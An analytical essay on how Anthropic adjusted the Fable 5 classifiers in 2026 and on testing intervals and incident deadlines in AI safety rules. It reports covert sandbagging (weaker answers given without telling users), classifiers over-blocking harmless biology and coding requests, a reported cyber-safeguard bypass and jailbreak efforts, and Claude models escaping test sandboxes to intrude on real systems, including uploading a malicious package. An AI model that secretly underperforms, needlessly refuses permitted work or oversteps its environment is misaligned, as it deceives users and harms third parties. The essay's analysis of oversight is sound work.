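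Retraining doesn't guarantee that a classifier will both miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones. If the developer trains it to catch an additional kind of request, it may also catch harmless requests that look similar. A developer can also reduce blocks by changing the policy to allow something the classifier used to block. An outsider therefore can't tell a better classifier from a more lenient one by counting blocks. They would also need to know how many harmful requests each version misses, and Anthropic's announcements give few such figures. In one outside test that Anthropic cited at launch, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the requests used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Because that result is already zero, the test can't show that a later classifier misses fewer harmful requests.

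### Five corrections in five months

Anthropic's quickest correction was to its hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. AI researchers and developers began to object within hours of the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that late the next evening, Anthropic announced it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8.

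In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had originally chosen hidden safeguards because users can probe visible ones, so those have to be robust, which takes time. It could also target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards also remove a monitoring signal, because users can't report a false positive they never notice.

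On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new cyber classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) recalls that people were convinced the model had become less intelligent. An outside tester then found that the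 model hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then loosened the restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which Anthropic published on 7 August 2026, describes how staff narrowed the classifier. They rewrote its "constitution", the set of rules on what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts to comment. They then used these rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful purposes). In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent.

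Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60 percent less often per session. This was partly because of a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them.

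Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November and was still the current version in early December. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

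Each delay in the table runs from the first public sign of the problem until the correction took effect, except in the first row, where it ends at the announcement.

| Problem | First public sign | Correction | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on AI development | 9 June | 10 June, promise of visible rerouting | 1 |
| Reported cyber bypass | 12 June | 1 July, new classifier | 19 |
| Almost all biology blocked | 9 June | 6 August, retrained classifier | 58 |
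| More harmless coding requests flagged | 30 June | 1 September, Fable 5.1 | 63 |
| Blocks remaining in Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 9 November, Fable 5.2 | 69 |

The delay for the bypass may be longer than 19 days, because Amazon's researchers found it before the order. But nobody could use it on Fable 5 during those 19 days, because the suspension had taken the model offline. Anthropic thus had a fast, crude correction that stopped everything and a slower, more precise one. The suspension also shortened users' experience of the strict biology setting, since Fable 5 was available for only about 39 of the 58 days.

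The longer delays came from the time it took to write rules, gather data, train and test, not from slow detection. Anthropic knew before the launch that it would block many harmless biology requests, and it warned of the coding false positives when it announced the classifier that caused them. Faster reports from users would have done little to shorten the delays.

### Cyber and biology moved separately

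The table shows why it is misleading to describe the changes up to August as a single threshold that swung too far towards caution and then back.

| Date | Cyber safeguards | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | wide margin | almost everything blocked |
| 1 July | tighter | no change announced |
| 6 August | no change announced | looser |
| 1 September | looser | August update kept |
| 9 November | looser | looser |

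Up to August, the cyber classifier had only tightened and the biology classifier had only loosened, and each change had its own cause. The total number of blocks could therefore have risen in July and fallen in August even though neither classifier had reversed direction. Anyone looking for oscillation should plot each classifier separately.

By September, the positions of the biology and cyber classifiers had reversed. Anthropic charges users for some biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but not for cyber requests blocked at that stage. It says the categories it charges for, including biology, had the lowest false-positive rates.

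The cyber safeguards reversed direction in September. If the two reductions of 60 percent are comparable, Fable 5.2 produces about 16 percent as many cyber blocks as Fable 5 did in July. For biology, reductions of 85 and 40 percent leave blocks at about 9 percent of the launch level. Both estimates are rough because the September figure covers only Claude Code, the November figures cover several products, and users may have stopped asking questions they expected the classifier to block.

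Anthropic tightened the cyber safeguards once and then relaxed them twice, which is at most a single swing. Repeated or growing oscillation would require Anthropic to tighten them again after having relaxed them too far, and nothing in the record up to December shows that.

It's also uncertain how much of the cyber relaxation came from a better classifier. In its system card for Fable 5.1, a document on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model's cyber abilities had increased, yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. A better classifier could explain this, but so could the way Anthropic defines false positives. It counts only "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which may leave out harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The announcement is also unclear, because it applies the figure of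 60 percent to false positives in one place and to all interventions in another.

A benchmark provides some independent evidence of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Both use the same underlying model, but Opus 4.8 took over whenever Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards intervened. If rerouting explains the whole gap, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5 percent of the tasks, and in more if Opus 4.8 solved some of them. paddo stresses that these were not cybersecurity tasks.

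### Starting strict

Anthropic's main argument for a strict launch was that the realistic alternative was to wait for better biology safeguards, which it estimated would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Launching let people in other fields use the new model in the meantime, and a user whose request triggered the classifier still got an answer from Opus. A false positive would also only waste someone's time or get them a weaker answer, whereas Anthropic feared that a miss could help someone develop a biological weapon. Kell and colleagues used similar reasoning when they advised fisheries to cut quotas faster than they raise them.

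Starting strict also helps with training, because staff can read the blocked requests, find the harmless ones and use them to improve the classifier. As with automatic threshold updates, though, they can't observe what a user would have done with the answer.

The classifiers caused the most trouble for a few groups. Two days after the launch, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, which was awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery. Understanding AI called the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model" and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

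Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible cyber and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views, and criticized the hidden limits most strongly. This reaction suggests that people will tolerate strict initial restrictions more readily if they can see when the restrictions affect them.

The August update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. It did much less for professional biologists, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, also from August, acknowledged that the company's most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks, although Anthropic's own scientists were using Mythos models to design proteins.

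Anthropic chose to verify professional users instead of relaxing the classifier for everyone. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos with more permissive biology safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic had promised access for some biomedical researchers "in the coming weeks", and the first participants had enrolled by 1 September, 84 days after the launch. A similar Cyber Verification Program at first covered only weaker models. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations could apply for Mythos through either program.

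Verification eases the trade-off because a request that is routine from a vaccine laboratory can be alarming from an anonymous account. But it adds another delay while Anthropic checks applicants, and it does little for people without institutional backing. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organizations.

### Was the July tightening necessary?

Anthropic argued that the bypass reported by Amazon had breached only the safety margin and exposed nothing dangerous. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

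If this is right, the new classifier gave little protection against real attacks, because an attacker could have used another model. It also caused two months of extra false positives for programmers. The correction would then have been too strong for the deviation that prompted it.

There are still reasons to take the report seriously. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that it was harmless, and published the comparison only after more than two weeks of review. On 12 June the government couldn't have known how far the technique would extend. In a brief test before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, though nobody had found a complete one by 30 June.

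The disagreement was partly about the monitoring signal. The existence of a bypass set off the correction, whereas its severity became clear only later. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
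- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon report would presumably score low on the first. Such a scale would make the correction proportional to the danger, instead of the same for minor and major findings. But someone would have to judge the severity quickly, before the strict response does damage of its own.

### Complaints arrive before evidence of misuse

Users can spot a false positive right away because Fable 5 notifies them that it has switched models. The help page asks them to report mistaken blocks so that Anthropic can narrow the safeguards. But someone who gets harmful help has a strong reason not to report it, so Anthropic may never learn of such cases unless it looks for them.

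Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a week and misses 100 harmful ones. Five percent of the wrongful blocks draw complaints, and 1 percent of the misses are discovered, so staff see 500 complaints and one miss. If they relax the safeguard so that wrongful blocks halve and misses triple, they see 250 complaints and three misses. The change looks like a clear success, although 200 more harmful requests now get through every week.

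A rule driven by reports will therefore tend to loosen too far. It may also tighten abruptly when one serious miss becomes public, so many small relaxations could be interrupted by sudden restrictions. This is an inference from how the two errors come to light, and Fable 5's record doesn't confirm it. The one sudden tightening took effect about three weeks after launch, before Anthropic had relaxed any classifiers, so earlier relaxations can't have caused it.

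Anthropic searches for misses through a program where security researchers can submit jailbreaks, and by having its models check their own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude gives a short safety assessment after each response. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June, they have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is direct evidence that misses can stay hidden even from a company that monitors for them. The stronger classifier must make mistakes too, so the share of all misuse that self-assessment finds is unknown.

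Data retention also limits how well Anthropic can find misuse that the classifiers miss. At launch, Anthropic required all customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks. It deletes nearly all of this data afterwards, so it would have trouble tracing misuse that nobody suspected within a month. In September it began letting eligible business customers use the model with no retention until a new system is ready that stores the data with the customer. This addressed a common privacy complaint, but in the meantime it presumably makes the classifiers' misses in those customers' traffic harder to find.

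As models become more capable, each miss can also do more harm, even if the number of misses stays the same. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier exercise with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this didn't cross its next threshold for biological risk. Anthropic reduced biology blocks by about 40 percent in the same release.

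## Test intervals and reporting deadlines in AI safety rules

Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's classifiers case by case, but it also has a written framework for deciding when its models are dangerous enough to need more protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, and laws in the European Union and California set deadlines for reporting accidents. All of these work as slow feedback rules, in which tests or incident reports are the monitoring signal and the safeguard or postponement that follows is the constraint.

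These rules track the capabilities of AI models, which keep rising. A late correction is therefore more likely to leave the safeguards permanently behind those capabilities than to make them oscillate. This is an inference from simple arithmetic, but public dates give rough estimates of some of the delays.

### What starts a test and what follows

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), which was still listed as current in early December, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all released models and the riskiest internal ones. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be a month old when it appears and seven months old just before the next report.

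Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed. For an internal model, it has 30 days from when it judges that the model poses significantly greater risks, so the deadline doesn't limit how long Anthropic can take to reach that judgment.

Anthropic's response depends on which threshold is reached. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For automated AI research, it plans to log and check all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish its progress. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

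The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress can therefore lift the restriction even if the danger is unchanged. Anthropic may also change the safeguards described in a Risk Report as long as it reports noteworthy changes, though it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

OpenAI ties its tests to releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development. A competitor's release can loosen this rule too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything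 above medium risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second framework to meet Californian and European legal requirements, but kept the first as its foundation.

Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A 2025 revision replaced these intervals with regular tests and an "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next test. The company can test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the safety margin.

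### Anthropic's changing intervals

Anthropic's original policy also made allowance for delay. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin. Provided the tests can measure that margin, a model that passes one test will still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold when the next is due.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods. It also replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. Fisheries agencies also have to choose between frequent and thorough assessments.

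| Version | Interval | Main change in commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 3 months or 4× effective compute | no training or release without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | 6 months or 4× effective compute | same commitment, with less specific tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | unchanged | no promise to define the next level's tests in advance; narrower security standard |
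| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | company plans separate from stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | unchanged | automated-research threshold redefined twice |

Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, on average about 34 days apart. Over roughly the same period it published only two Risk Reports, in February and August. The second change to the research threshold took effect on 8 July, one week before the August report's coverage date. This change made clear that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. As with northern cod, changing the definition makes earlier and later assessments harder to compare.

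### Why the safeguards trail

Suppose a risk r rises at a steady slope m, and the safeguards always suit the risk as it was L units of time ago. The gap is then

r(t) − r(t − L) = m × L

The gap stays the same size and in the same direction, so the safeguards are always too weak. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year. With a six-month delay, the safeguards would suit models about seven points weaker than the current ones. If Anthropic followed its slowest permitted schedule, its published assessment would be about one point behind on publication and eight points behind just before the next report.

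The index measures capability, not danger, so seven points might matter a great deal when models are close to being able to help with a weapon and not matter when they are far from it.

These rules lag rather than oscillate because the safeguards have little effect on what the tests measure. A lower fishing quota leaves more fish in the sea, but a stricter classifier doesn't make the next model less capable. Partial corrections leave a larger gap than full ones. If a company closes only half the gap at each six-monthly review, the gap just before each review settles at 14 points, even if the data are current.

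Faster progress also widens the gap. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's pace of progress, based partly on confidential data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows what would happen if the index rose twice as fast.

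| Points gained per year | Gap with a 3-month delay | Gap with a 6-month delay | Gap with a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 28 | 7 | 14 | 28 |

To keep the gap at seven points after such a doubling, a developer would have to cut the delay from six months to three, the interval Anthropic gave up in 2024.

### A threshold crossed on a forecast

Acting on a forecast can compensate for delay. Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grew ninefold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold in one year.

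The August Risk Report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

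METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. A shorter review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out 97 days after that date. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but it requires a review only for heavily redacted reports on models past the research threshold, or when the company's oversight trust requests one.

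Anthropic acknowledged the problem in a stock-market filing on 2 November, writing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Eight days later, according to Zinner, it declared the threshold met based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It had just assessed its newest model, Mythos 5.2, as not meeting it.

Acting on a forecast can save months, but outsiders can't easily check this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

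Slower progress would also narrow the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI development, though he considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause limits what the public can use, but the gap inside the company will shrink only if development there also slows.

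A speed limit could also bring back the risk of oscillation, because if tests determined how fast a company could develop new models, the limit would affect what the tests measure. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the pace of development.

### Legal deadlines

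The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines in days. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, has its own deadlines.

| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
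| EU code | serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | death | 10 days |
| EU code | serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

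These delays are short compared with the six months between assessments. At 14 points a year, the index rises by about 0.6 points in 15 days. But the deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The deadlines apply to companies and don't set how soon a regulator must respond.

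Changing the scope of the law takes longer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. To change this threshold, the European Commission adopts a delegated act, a legal measure that amends details of a law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend this by another three, so this stage can add six months to the time needed for drafting and consultation. In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by designating an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

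### The intrusions during tests

Incidents in 2026 show how long a regulatory response can take. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in its September assessment that the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

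| Date | Event | Days since first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its first disclosure | 0 |
| 2 August | the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | 3 |
| 9 September | Anthropic makes its last disclosure about the four cases | 41 |
| mid-October | outlets report that the Commission has questioned Anthropic and OpenAI | about 77 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open that month | 127 |

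The October and December reports reached a wider audience through The Next Web and Reuters. Neither investigation seems to have opened by 5 December, so the full delay is longer than 127 days. The intrusions also happened some time before Anthropic disclosed them. At the September rate, the capabilities index would have risen by about five points between the first disclosure and the December report.

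By then, Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 twice. The second replacement, Mythos 5.2, was less prone to breaking out of test environments, according to Pogorelec. An investigation could still be useful, because a company that contains its tests poorly may do so again with a newer model. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. Settling that question could cause further delay.

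Governments can act faster, as the US export-control order of June 2026 showed. The European response is slower partly because the Commission is gathering information first, which may help it avoid an unnecessary restriction.

### Frequent revision or stable commitments

Anthropic makes the main case for frequent revision, arguing that fixed tests become outdated and that lists of safeguards for future models are too rigid. It also says that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI develops.

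Critics reply that a commitment is of little use if a company can change it when keeping it becomes difficult. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's new safety goals are explicitly not hard commitments, although the company says missing them would reflect poorly on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI for generally not specifying, in the sections on safeguards, how much assurance it needs.

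The case for revision is strongest for the tests themselves. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Keeping such a test for the sake of stability would leave the rule without a useful signal.

That is a weaker reason to change what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required the company to have stronger safeguards in place for a model that needed them, or else to reduce the interim risk promptly to an acceptable level. The current policy relies more on plans and public reports. Anthropic counts the pressure its earlier policy put on staff among that policy's successes, which is some evidence that firm obligations speed up safeguards.

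Revising a threshold just as models approach it also invites suspicion. The July 2026 revision doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic avoid its research threshold, since the company declared that threshold met four months later. But outsiders could judge such changes more easily if developers reported their results under both the old and new definitions for a while.
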